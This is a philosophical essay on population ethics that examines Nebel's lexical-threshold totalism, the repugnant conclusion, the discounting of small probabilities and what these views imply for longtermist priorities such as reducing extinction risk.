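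The standard lexical order ranks totals by *i* and uses *t* only to break ties. Under this order, no quantity of mild pleasure can make up for a shortfall in important goods, so both repugnant conclusions and McTaggart's conclusion are false.

This only helps if important goods don't come in tiny amounts. Otherwise a vast population with a trace of friendship each could have a larger *i* than ten billion flourishing people, and the repugnant conclusion would return. Nebel suggests that the important good might be all-or-nothing, such as being autonomous or leading a meaningful life. Or it might require a combination of things, such as close relationships, some understanding of what makes life worthwhile and the chance to accomplish something, so that anyone who had it at all would have quite a good life. Hedonists who think that pleasures differ only in amount can't use either suggestion.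 Nebel accepts this, and thinks that how we should add up well-being may well depend on what well-being is. Parfit's perfectionism avoids that dependence by allowing that the worse of two worlds may contain far more well-being, but it therefore abandons totalism, which Nebel wants to keep.

### Why a milder order collapses

The dictionary order is extreme because it makes a single excellent life better than any number of mediocre ones, and lets the slightest gain in important goods justify any loss of trivial ones. Most philosophers attracted to lexical views want a weaker view, on which enough excellent lives are better than any number of mediocre lives, but one excellent life need not be. In the usual terms, excellent lives would be weakly but not strongly superior to mediocre ones.

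Nebel uses a proof by Karsten Klint Jensen to show that this position is unstable. Suppose that ten billion excellent lives are better than any number of mediocre lives, but that one excellent life is not better than a million mediocre ones. By completeness, the principle that of any two populations at least one is at least as good as the other, the million mediocre lives are at least as good as the one excellent life. Separability lets us add the same people to both sides:

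1. Add a million mediocre lives to each side. Two million mediocre lives are at least as good as one excellent life plus a million mediocre ones.
2. Go back to the original comparison and add one excellent life to each side. A million mediocre lives plus one excellent life are at least as good as two excellent lives.
3. By transitivity, two million mediocre lives are at least as good as two excellent lives.

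Repeating these steps gives three million mediocre lives for three excellent ones, four million for four, and eventually 10^16 for ten billion. That contradicts the first assumption. So weak superiority turns into strong superiority, whatever numbers we choose.

Nebel won't give up transitivity, and a theory without separability could hardly treat a population's value as a sum. The remaining option is to reject completeness, which many philosophers already doubt. Completeness says that for any two things, either one is better or they are equally good. But neither of the Beatles albums *Revolver* and *Rubber Soul* seems better than the other, and they don't seem equally good either, since adding one more great song to *Revolver* would not make it the better album. Totalists could likewise treat some populations as incommensurable.

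The same steps, with "better than" in place of "at least as good as", show that if some number of mediocre lives were better than one excellent life, some number would be better than ten billion excellent lives. So if we reject the repugnant conclusion, no number of mediocre lives can be better than even one excellent life. At most, they can be incommensurable with it. Nebel thinks this difference from the strong view affects what we may do. Suppose we can either spare a torture victim a few hours of agony or cure a vast number of mild headaches. On the strong view, curing the headaches would be wrong. On Nebel's view, either choice is permissible, but if we could spare the victim a year of torture, we would have to do that.

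### The lexical-threshold rule

The rule that delivers these verdicts has two thresholds. The first, Δ, applies to important goods: a gain larger than Δ outweighs any trivial loss whatever. The second, δ, applies to trivial goods and marks how large a trivial loss a gain of Δ can outweigh. A total (*i*₁, *t*₁) is at least as great as a total (*i*₂, *t*₂) if and only if one of these conditions holds:

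1. *i*₁ − *i*₂ > Δ; or
2. *i*₁ ≥ *i*₂, and either
   - (a) *t*₁ ≥ *t*₂, or
   - (b) (*i*₁ − *i*₂) / (*t*₂ − *t*₁) > Δ/δ.

Lexical-threshold totalism says that a greater total is better, and that two totals are incommensurable if neither is at least as great as the other. The comparison depends only on the difference between the totals, so adding the same people to both sides never changes the result, and separability holds.

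As an example, suppose Δ is 10, δ is 1,000, an excellent life is (4, 50) and a mediocre life is (0, 1). One excellent life has an important gain of 4 over *m* mediocre lives, whose total is (0, *m*). This gain is too small for condition 1. If *m* is 50 or less, the excellent life is better by condition 2(a). If *m* is larger, condition 2(b) requires 4/(*m* − 50) to be greater than 10/1,000, which is true as long as *m* is less than 450.

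| Excellent lives | Total | Better than | Incommensurable with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 50) | up to 449 mediocre lives | 450 or more |
| 2 | (8, 100) | up to 899 mediocre lives | 900 or more |
| 3 | (12, 150) | any number of mediocre lives | none |

Without δ, the excellent life would not even be better than 51 mediocre lives, because it would have one less unit of trivial goods and its important gain would fall short of Δ. With δ, each important unit is worth at least 100 trivial ones, and the exchange rate becomes infinite above the threshold. The change is abrupt, since an important gain of exactly 10 outweighs only trivial losses below 1,000, while a gain of 10.1 outweighs a loss of any size.

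### Gradual sequences of lives

Many philosophers distrust lexical views because lives seem to differ by degrees. A long sequence of lives could run from excellent to mediocre, with each life only slightly worse than the one before. If, at every step, enough of the slightly worse lives would be better than any given number of the slightly better ones, then by transitivity enough mediocre lives would be better than any given number of excellent ones. To avoid this conclusion, a lexical view must hold that at some step, no number of the slightly worse lives is better than a certain number of the slightly better ones. It seems absurd that so small a difference should matter so much.

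Nebel replies that the slightly better lives need not be superior at this step, since the two groups may be incommensurable. He also compares the argument to the paradox of the heap. It can be vague whether someone is capable of deep relationships, and so whether her life is excellent, and it can also be vague where Δ lies. At least in classical logic, any sequence of lives from excellent to mediocre must contain an excellent life followed by one that is not excellent, which seems just as incredible when we look at any particular pair. Ordinary totalists have the same difficulty around zero, where a nanosecond of pleasure must make the difference between a life worth living and one that is not. Any number of the first kind of life is then better than any number of the second.

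Thornley (2023), in *Papers in Population Ethics*, turns the objection into a dilemma. If completeness holds, a lexical view implies that for some pair of neighbouring lives in the sequence, differing by, say, one second of pain, one life of the better kind is better than any number of the other. If completeness fails, the incommensurability must be unusually radical. In an ordinary case, a job requiring 40 hours a week is worse than one requiring 39 hours and 59 minutes at equal pay. A raise might make the two incommensurable, but a bigger raise would make the first job better. With the neighbouring lives, adding more of the worse kind can take them from worse to incommensurable, but adding still more can never make them better.

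Nebel's theory takes the second option. Thornley argues that views on which enough good lives can outweigh anything face a matching dilemma, so he does not conclude that we should return to ordinary totalism. One possibility is that one more second of pain can turn a long, turbulent life from good to neutral or bad, so that any number of lives without that second is better than any number with it. The other is that some population is no worse than heaven and no better than hell. This seems right, and it makes gradual sequences a problem for nearly everyone.

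Moreno, in *The (Im)possibility of Prudence*, raises a difficulty more specific to Nebel's theory by applying it to periods within one life. Suppose that any level of well-being from 50 up counts as important. Then one period far enough above 50 is better than a life with one period at 50 followed by any number of periods at 49. This is easier to accept when the longer life is an oyster's than when it belongs to someone who is decently happy for a million years. Moreno's alternative places the only threshold at unbearable suffering. That prevents mild pleasures from outweighing torture but leaves the ordinary repugnant conclusion in place.

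### Huemer's two charities

Nebel considers risk the most serious problem for lexical views. He takes his main example from Huemer, who used it against Parfit's perfectionism. One charity is certain to give trivial benefits, such as anti-itch ointment, to a great many people. The other has some probability *p* of producing an important good large enough to exceed Δ, perhaps by freeing enslaved children. If *p* is 1, we should support the second charity however many people the first would help. Huemer asks what happens when *p* is lower.

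If we should still support the important charity at any probability of success above zero, we should spend everything on tiny chances of important goods. If we should support it only when success is certain, the lexical view never applies in practice, because nothing is certain. If there is a cut-off probability, two important charities might each fall just below it but together exceed it, so we would be required to refuse each of them and also to fund both.

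Nebel's answer is the weak threshold view, which multiplies important and trivial goods by their probabilities separately and applies the lexical-threshold rule to the expected amounts. Above some probability, we must choose the important charity over the trivial one. Below it, we may choose either if the trivial benefits are large enough, but we are never required to refuse the important charity, so the contradiction disappears. It may seem odd that we should fund both important charities when neither is obligatory alone. Nebel compares this to promising a friend that you will give a cookie to each of her two children. If you have already eaten one cookie, eating the other may not be a further wrong.

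The view is milder still if we can divide the money. Suppose, with the thresholds above, that each important charity has a 40% chance of producing 20 important units, and that giving the same sum to the trivial charity produces 1,000 trivial units. Funding both important charities produces 16 expected important units, so it is better than giving everything to the trivial charity. But replacing one of them with the trivial charity loses 8 expected important units and gains 1,000 trivial ones, which makes the two plans incommensurable. So the view has the unparadoxical implication that we have to fund at least one important charity.

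If the weak threshold view applies a fixed threshold to expected amounts, it can permit choosing an option that is certain to turn out worse. Suppose that, if a coin lands heads, option X produces 11 more important units than option Y and a million fewer trivial ones. If it lands tails, X produces one more trivial unit than Y and the same number of important ones. X has the better outcome either way. But its expected gain in important units is only 5.5, which is below the threshold, and its expected loss in trivial units is about 500,000, so the options are incommensurable and the view permits choosing Y.

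Nebel himself worries about the implication that we may always support the important charity, however unlikely it is to succeed. He replies first that, in real cases, helping enough people in small ways usually has some chance of producing important goods too. He also argues that tiny probabilities are a problem for everyone. Suppose a demon will either torture 10^301 people or toss a coin until it lands heads, up to some maximum number of tosses. If the demon tosses the coin, it will torture 2 people if heads first comes up on toss one, 4 if on toss two, 8 if on toss three, and so on. The coin seems the better choice, because it would take about a thousand tails in a row to produce as many victims. Yet each possible toss adds one to the expected number of victims, so with a high enough maximum the coin is worse in expectation.

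Ordinary totalism has its own trouble here. Nebel cites a result by Gustaf Arrhenius and Orri Stefánsson that, if we maximise expected value, it would be better to accept a 99.9% chance of creating any number of horrible lives than to guarantee a population of excellent lives, provided that the remaining 0.1% chance would bring enough mediocre lives. This is a fair point against ordinary totalism, but it doesn't make the permissiveness of Nebel's theory any more plausible. Thornley raises a more general difficulty for lexical views. These views escape several of Arrhenius's proofs that no theory of population ethics can meet a short list of plausible conditions. But they do not escape Thornley's versions of the proofs, which restate the conditions in terms of risk and require only that a large enough benefit elsewhere can make up for a slightly higher risk of harm to one person.

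### The clash with Minimal Prudence

The problem of risk also arises for one person, and there the theory conflicts with the argument about Sally. Compare a guaranteed life at (0, 2) with a one-in-a-thousand chance of an excellent life at (4, 50) and otherwise a life at (0, 1). The expected amounts for the gamble are

*i* = 0.001 × 4 = 0.004

*t* = (0.001 × 50) + (0.999 × 1) = 1.049.

The gamble offers 0.004 more important goods and 0.951 fewer trivial ones. The ratio is about 0.0042, which is below the required 0.01, so the prospects are incommensurable. The guaranteed life has no important goods, so it can't be better than a gamble with any chance of them, even one in a googolplex. The gamble is better if that chance is above one in 449.

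Minimal Prudence requires that the guaranteed life be better for some pair of mediocre levels and some small enough probability. On Nebel's theory, the guaranteed life is never better, so Z is not better for Sally than A+, and the argument for the repugnant conclusion fails at that step. Francis's version fails at the step from R4 to R5, which relies on Prudence in the same way.

In the 2019 article, Nebel called Minimal Prudence "beyond serious doubt" and dismissed the one-person version of Parfit's perfectionism as absurdly reckless. Lexical-threshold totalism is only slightly less reckless. Perfectionism requires Sally's parents to choose A+ over Z however small *p* is, whereas Nebel's theory only permits them to. But he had objected that it is irrational to prefer such a gamble and unreasonable to choose it for someone else, which counts against permitting the choice as well. Nebel mentions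 that the result could be softened by requiring every rational agent to have some probability below which she would refuse the gamble, though not the same one for everybody. Sally's parents would then have to draw a line somewhere, but the guaranteed life still wouldn't be better for her, contrary to Minimal Prudence.

With these numbers, there is also a gap between what is better for each person and what is better overall. If 3,000 children are offered the one-in-a-thousand gamble, it is incommensurable with the guaranteed life for each child. For all of them together, its expected important gain is 12, which exceeds the threshold, so the gamble is better overall although it is better for none of them. In 2019, Nebel attributed the feeling of repugnance to this kind of gap.

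### Doubts about incommensurability

Nebel has since come to doubt a premise his theory depends on. In a footnote to the chapter, he reports "serious doubts about the possibility of incommensurability" and refers to his work with Cian Dorr and Jake Zuehl. In *The Case for Comparability*, the three defend a principle about every comparative expression in natural language, whether "taller", "better" or "more coffee". If each of two things is at least as *F* as itself, then one of them is at least as *F* as the other. The condition excludes things the comparison doesn't apply to, such as the square root of two, which has no height. They treat the principle as part of the logic of comparatives, like transitivity. Someone who hears that John is "glofer" than Mary and Mary is "glofer" than Fred can use transitivity to infer that John is glofer than Fred, without knowing what the word means.

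If the principle holds for "better" and for "more well-being", no two populations are incommensurable in the way that lexical-threshold totalism needs. In a companion paper, *Consequences of Comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl draw conclusions from the principle about preference, credence and choice, and acknowledge that opponents may treat these as more reasons to reject it. Carlson and Risberg dispute one set of arguments for the principle, so totalists do not yet have to give up incommensurability.

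Those who give up incompleteness face the collapse proof again. Vagueness can't replace it, because on the standard classical accounts each way of making the thresholds precise would yield a complete ranking, and the proof would apply to every one of them. Totalists must then either accept the repugnant conclusion or hold that one excellent life is better than any number of mediocre ones. If they choose the second option, rank lives by the dictionary order and judge gambles by expected amounts, their view requires Sally's parents to take the one-in-a-googolplex gamble, as perfectionism did, instead of merely permitting it.

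## Small chances, many possible people and longtermist priorities

Someone who accepts Nebel's claims about Sally can still avoid the repugnant conclusion by rejecting Weak Pareto for Equal Risk, the principle that an egalitarian prospect is better overall if it is better for each person who might exist. Nebel defends the principle by adding possible people one at a time and asking opponents to explain how one more person could make a difference. Kosonen (2021), in *Discounting Small Probabilities Solves the Intrapersonal Addition Paradox*, answers that each person's chance of an excellent life may be too small to matter even though the chance that somebody gets one is not.

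### Ignoring small chances

There are independent reasons to consider ignoring small chances. The St. Petersburg game works like the demon's coin tosses, but with dollars won instead of victims tortured and no maximum number of tosses. The expected winnings are therefore infinite, but few people would pay even $20 to play. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli responded that we should treat very unlikely cases as if they had no chance of happening. Those who accept this idea disagree widely about the threshold. Kosonen (2022) reports in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* that Buffon put it at 1 in 10,000 (roughly the chance that a 56-year-old man dies within a day), Condorcet at 1 in 144,768, and the contemporary philosopher Bradley Monton at about 1 in 2 quadrillion.

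Discounting small probabilities supports Minimal Prudence, because Sally's parents should then ignore a one-in-a-googolplex chance of a wonderful life and need only compare a life at *z* with a worse one at *z−*. Kosonen also grants the Probable Addition Principle and so accepts the intrapersonal repugnant conclusion, but admits in a footnote that discounters may not be entitled to the principle. If they ignore state 1, the only outcome left for Sally in prospect A is nonexistence.

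To reject the repugnant conclusion itself, Kosonen adds a principle called Risky Non-Repugnance. According to this principle, if *q* is the smallest probability that we should not ignore, a chance *q* of at least one excellent life is better than any number of guaranteed mediocre lives. Kosonen finds this seemingly extreme claim acceptable in some cases, such as when the alternative is a vast number of ten-second lives that each contain one faintly pleasant feeling.

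Suppose that *q* is one in a million and that many couples face a choice like that of Sally's parents, each with an independent one-in-a-billion chance of a child with an excellent life. If 1,000 couples take the chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is just below one in a million, so we should ignore it. If 1,001 take it, the probability is above one in a million, and the gamble is better overall than 1,001 guaranteed mediocre lives, even though the mediocre life is still better for each child. Weak Pareto therefore holds for 1,000 possible people but fails for 1,001, because their chances add up. In Nebel's own argument, the gap between each person's chance of an excellent life and the chance that somebody has one is as wide as it can be, since prospect A* makes it certain that somebody does.

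Totalists who discount small probabilities have the same problem if an excellent life is more than about a billion times as good as a mediocre one. A one-in-a-million chance of an excellent life then has a higher expected value than 1,001 mediocre lives.

Kosonen also gives a more everyday example, in which someone fires a gun into the air at a crowded celebration. Everyone enjoys a few seconds of excitement, and each person's chance of being hit is small enough to ignore, but the bullet will probably hit someone. If we discount such small chances, firing the gun is better for each person but clearly worse overall. This case counts against a broader principle than Nebel's, because the victim ends up worse off than everyone else and the prospect is therefore not egalitarian. But it shows why discounters can't simply do whatever is better for each person, since they would then have to permit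 terrible harms for trivial benefits.

### Near-certain hell

Barrington (2022), in *Superiority Discounting Implies the Preposterous Conclusion*, argues that combining discounting with the superiority of excellent lives is worse than accepting the repugnant conclusion. Take the same threshold of one in a million, and let lives at level 80 or above count as excellent. Prospect A offers a person a one-in-a-million chance of a life at 80 and otherwise no life. Prospect Z guarantees a mediocre life. On the combined view, A is better. Barrington then changes the prospects in steps, none of which affects this ranking:

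1. Z gains a chance of an excellent life that is just below one in a million. The combined view ignores it.
2. Z's mediocre lives improve to just below level 80. They are still not excellent.
3. In the ignored state, Z now gives a life at 100 ("heaven") and A a life at −100 ("hell").
4. A gives hell in the remaining state too, where it used to give no life. This makes no difference to a view that aims to maximise the chance of an excellent life.
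5. A million states like the ignored one, each just below the threshold, take up nearly all of the probability.
6. The outcomes contain many people instead of one.

The final prospects are as follows, where *n* is as large as one likes.

| Prospect | One state (0.0999%) | One state (0.0001%) | A million states (99.9% in total) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | *n* people at −100 | 10 billion people at 80 | *n* people at −100 |
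| Z | *n* people just below 80 | *n* people just below 80 | *n* people at 100 |

The combined view takes account of only the first two states, and only A produces excellent lives in either of them. So A is better on this view, even though it makes hell 99.9999% likely and Z makes heaven 99.9% likely. Barrington calls this the Preposterous Conclusion.

The fifth step works only against views that discount states one by one. If we instead add up each prospect's chances of excellent lives before discounting, we get 99.9% for Z and one in a million for A, so we favour Z. Barrington concedes this in a footnote but finds it unclear how to fill in the details. What Kosonen calls Tail Discounting, which ignores the very best and very worst outcomes of a prospect, is one candidate. Barrington doesn't discuss it, but it seems to avoid the fifth step, because heaven is far too probable in Z to fall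 within the ignored tail. Other repairs are less successful. If the threshold depends on the probability of the most likely state, Barrington can divide the states more finely. If we discount small differences between the prospects' chances of excellent lives, we violate transitivity.

But avoiding the fifth step is not enough, because after the fourth, A already makes hell nearly certain while Z guarantees a very good life. This happens because the view, as Barrington describes it, gives bad lives no weight against excellent ones, not because of discounting. Its defenders could make avoiding horrible lives as important as securing excellent ones, but Barrington would then replace hell with a life just short of horrible. This milder result seems a fairer measure of the drawbacks of Kosonen's reply, since Risky Non-Repugnance compares excellent lives only with mediocre ones.

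Discounting also has problems that don't involve superiority. In a lottery with ten million different, equally likely prizes, the probability of every outcome is below the threshold, yet we shouldn't ignore them all. Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that any procedure for handling such lotteries either again gives too much weight to tiny chances of enormous value or produces cyclic preferences. In the 2022 thesis, Kosonen finds that even the more plausible versions of discounting leave people open to a series of trades that makes them worse off for certain, and concludes that these problems with discounting "undermine its plausibility as a theory of instrumental rationality".

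### Weak Pareto without Sally

Francis gives a reason to doubt Weak Pareto that doesn't depend on ignoring small chances. The argument combines Weak Pareto with one modest claim about individuals. If someone exists in the same states under two prospects, and one gives her better chances of being better off, that prospect is better for her. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely states and 999 separate groups of ten billion possible people.

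| Prospect | Each of the first 999 states | Last state |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | a different group at *a* | all 999 groups at *z−* |
| M2 | a different group at *z* | all 999 groups at *a* |

Each person exists in exactly two states, her own group's and the last. Under both prospects, she has an excellent life in one of them and a mediocre life in the other. The mediocre life is better under M2, so M2 is better for her, and by Weak Pareto it is better overall. But moving from M1 to M2 means a 99.9% chance that ten billion people will have mediocre lives instead of excellent ones. The only gain is in the last state, where a population 999 times as large has excellent lives instead of mediocre ones. Francis thinks that anyone who rejects the repugnant conclusion denies that numbers alone can matter this much. The argument does not rely on transitivity, Minimal Prudence or Probable Addition, and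 noncomparativists can accept its claim about individuals.

Two further consequences seem to follow, though none of these authors draws them. First, discounting small chances can't explain what is wrong with M2, because one in a thousand is ten times Buffon's threshold and far above the others. Second, Nebel's later theory, lexical-threshold totalism, ranks M2 above M1 because it compares expected amounts of goods. The expected number of excellent lives is 9.99 billion under both prospects (0.999 × 10 billion and 0.001 × 9.99 trillion), so M2 ranks higher because its mediocre lives are better. Someone who finds M2 as hard to accept as Z therefore can't be satisfied with this theory.

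### Valuing what lives contain

Nebel suggests a more promising explanation, which is that we value friendship, creative work and the like mainly as things for the world to contain. M1 makes them nearly certain to exist on a large scale, whereas M2 makes this very unlikely. Francis thinks that those who reject the repugnant conclusion are committed to something like this explanation. They might, for example, violate separability by holding that the difference between ten billion excellent lives and none matters more than the difference between twenty billion and ten billion, although the second ten billion people benefit just as much from their lives.

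Nebel notices that if he is right about where the repugnance comes from, critics of classical utilitarianism treat people as mere containers of value, since they would keep certain goods in the world even when every possible person would be better off with a different prospect. Critics usually make this charge against utilitarians, and the repugnant conclusion seems to illustrate it. But a utilitarian could accept the repugnant conclusion out of concern for each of those possible people. Francis takes the option of rejecting Weak Pareto seriously but leans towards keeping it and accepting the repugnant conclusion. Rejecting Weak Pareto would leave older arguments, such as the mere addition paradox, unanswered.

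### Longtermism and totalism

Nebel doesn't argue for or against longtermism in either work, but both bear on totalism, which offers the simplest argument for it. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that effects on the far future are the most important feature of what we do today, and they assume total utilitarianism to keep the calculations simple. They estimate that bednets against malaria save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives for every $100. They also estimate that $1 billion of careful spending on AI safety would lower the risk of an existential catastrophe by at least 0.001 percentage points. On the lowest of their three estimates of the future population, every $100 of this spending does as much good as saving 100 lives.

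Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that the case for preventing extinction might depend on totalism or a similarly controversial view. On person-affecting views, early extinction is not worse for the people who never come to exist, so it may be no great loss. But they also consider futures in which an AI system or a dictator takes permanent control and the population is large either way. Improving those lives is good on most views about population size. The exceptions are views on which outcomes with different people are never comparable, which they reject as implausible. They think their argument does not depend on totalism, but may depend on their treatment of very small probabilities.

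*Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) includes work by supporters and critics of longtermism, and several contributors ask how much the case for it depends on particular moral theories or risks. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney point out that the standard arguments concern a small set of risks and choices. They distinguish this minimal view from the claim that the far future determines the value of nearly everything we do.

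### Extinction, numbers and quality

The table shows what the responses to Nebel's paradox seem to imply for three longtermist aims. Most entries are inferences from the views themselves.

| Position | Preventing extinction | Enlarging the future population | Raising its quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting the repugnant conclusion | Very valuable if totalism is also true | Enough extra lives make up for lower quality | Valuable, but numbers can outweigh it |
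| Noncomparativism | Not better for those who would otherwise never exist, but perhaps better overall | The same | Valuable on most versions |
| Lexical-threshold totalism | Very valuable if many future lives would be excellent | Matters most if the extra lives are excellent | Creating excellent lives in place of mediocre ones comes first |
| Discounting | Depends on whose chance of success counts | Depends on the theory of population ethics | Depends on the chance of success |

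Accepting the repugnant conclusion doesn't by itself make anyone a longtermist. The number of mediocre lives needed to outweigh a population of excellent ones could be larger than any population that will ever be possible. For totalists, on the scale used earlier, raising a whole population from mediocre to excellent is worth as much as making it fifty times larger. So even totalists should prioritize quality of life over population size if quality is easier to change. They can also disagree about extinction. Alexandrie and Eden (2025) argue in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* that reducing extinction risk is not uniquely cost-effective in standard population models.

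Noncomparativists cannot argue against extinction on the grounds that it would be worse for the people who would never exist, but they can still think that a world with more good lives is better. If they combine the conditional-on-existence view with Nebel's premises about populations, however, enlarging a population of equally good lives adds no value.

A common alternative is neutrality, the view that adding a person with a good life makes the world neither better nor worse. Steele (2022), in *Neutrality about creating good lives*, argues that it gives little protection against longtermism. Suppose that two people have lives at levels 3 and 4. Neutrality implies that adding a third person at level 1 does not make things worse. It would then be better if all three were at level 3, because the total would be higher and everyone would be equal. So having three people at level 3 can't be worse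 than having the original two, even though the person at level 4 drops to level 3. In the same way, enough future lives could offset losses to people alive today.

Neutrality also has an opposite implication, which Steele finds more disturbing. It plausibly makes a peaceful world with many excellent future lives incommensurable with extinction, even though peace would be an enormous gain for people already alive. Steele concludes that critics of longtermism should question its empirical assumptions instead.

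In *Prudential Longtermism*, Gustafsson and Kosonen suggest another way for person-affecting views to lead to longtermism. There is a small chance that anti-ageing treatments and mind uploading will let people who already exist live into the far future, so our actions might affect their lives then. Discounting could weaken this argument if the chance is small enough.

Lexical-threshold totalism rejects the repugnant conclusion but seems to leave the usual longtermist argument almost intact. On Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate, spending $1 billion on AI safety is worth a billion lives in expectation, while spending it on bednets saves 250,000. If an excellent life contains 4 units of important goods and only one in a thousand of the future lives would be excellent, AI safety produces 4 million expected units, compared with at most 1 million from bednets. The difference is far greater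 than the threshold of 10 used earlier. But if future lives would all be mediocre, no number of them could outweigh a loss of more than 10 units today. The theory therefore makes the kind of future we would be saving much more important.

### Discounting and the far future

Kosonen argues that discounting does not undermine longtermism either. An online *Summary* of the working paper *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* describes replies to three arguments. According to the low-risks argument, existential risks are too improbable to consider. Kosonen replies that the risks for this century are above any reasonable threshold. One could describe a risk so narrowly that it falls below the threshold, such as extinction by asteroid on 4 January 2055, but the simplest version of discounting doesn't specify how narrowly to describe risks. Tail Discounting also doesn't ignore extinction,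 provided that better and worse outcomes are both likely enough to keep it out of the tails.

According to the small-future argument, if we ignore unlikely possibilities such as settling space, the future has too few people for longtermism to be true. Kosonen compares three ways of reducing extinction risk with spending $10,000 on bednets, which would save 2.5 lives. For each way, dividing 2.5 by the reduction in risk gives the number of future lives at which it would do as well as the bednets.

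| Use of $10,000 | Reduction in extinction risk this century | Future lives needed |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 in 10 billion | 25 billion |
| Pandemic prevention | 1 in 50 trillion | 125 trillion |
| Asteroid detection | 1 in 33,000 trillion | 82,500 trillion |

If 11 billion people are alive at any time and live for 80 years on average, there will be 12 trillion future people in the next 87,000 years, which is enough for AI safety. Over a million years, the average lifespan of a hominin species, there would be about 140 trillion, which is enough for pandemic prevention as well. A billion years would be enough for all three. But these comparisons treat a life that would otherwise never begin as equal in value to a life saved by a bednet. They show that discounting is compatible with longtermism for people whose population ethics is close to totalism, but they are less helpful to those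 who discount to avoid the repugnant conclusion.

The no-difference argument is harder to answer. Even if extinction is a serious risk, the chance that any one person's contribution will prevent it may be negligible. How much this matters depends on the threshold below which chances can be ignored. A 1-in-10-billion chance is far below Condorcet's threshold but well above Monton's, which would rule out only asteroid detection.

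Kosonen replies with a case in which an asteroid is approaching and we have many defences, each cheap and very unlikely to work. If we ignore each one's chance of success, we launch none, although launching them all would almost certainly save us. So we should perhaps ask whether everyone's efforts together have a significant chance of success. For $1 billion of spending on AI safety, the estimated chance is 1 in 100,000, which is above Condorcet's threshold but below Buffon's. Kosonen considers this estimate conservative because it is based on a 0.1% risk from AI. With the median expert estimate of 5%, the chance would be 1 in 2,000.

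A commenter on the *Summary* objects that consequentialists have no reason to care about this collective chance, because they should compare the options open to them, and they can't choose what everyone else does. Rule utilitarians could answer that we should follow the rules that would be best if everyone followed them, but the commenter doubts that a rule's merits in that case matter to someone who can't control what others do. The objection does not apply to the reply to Nebel when a single choice is made between A* and Z, because that choice determines every possible person's chances.
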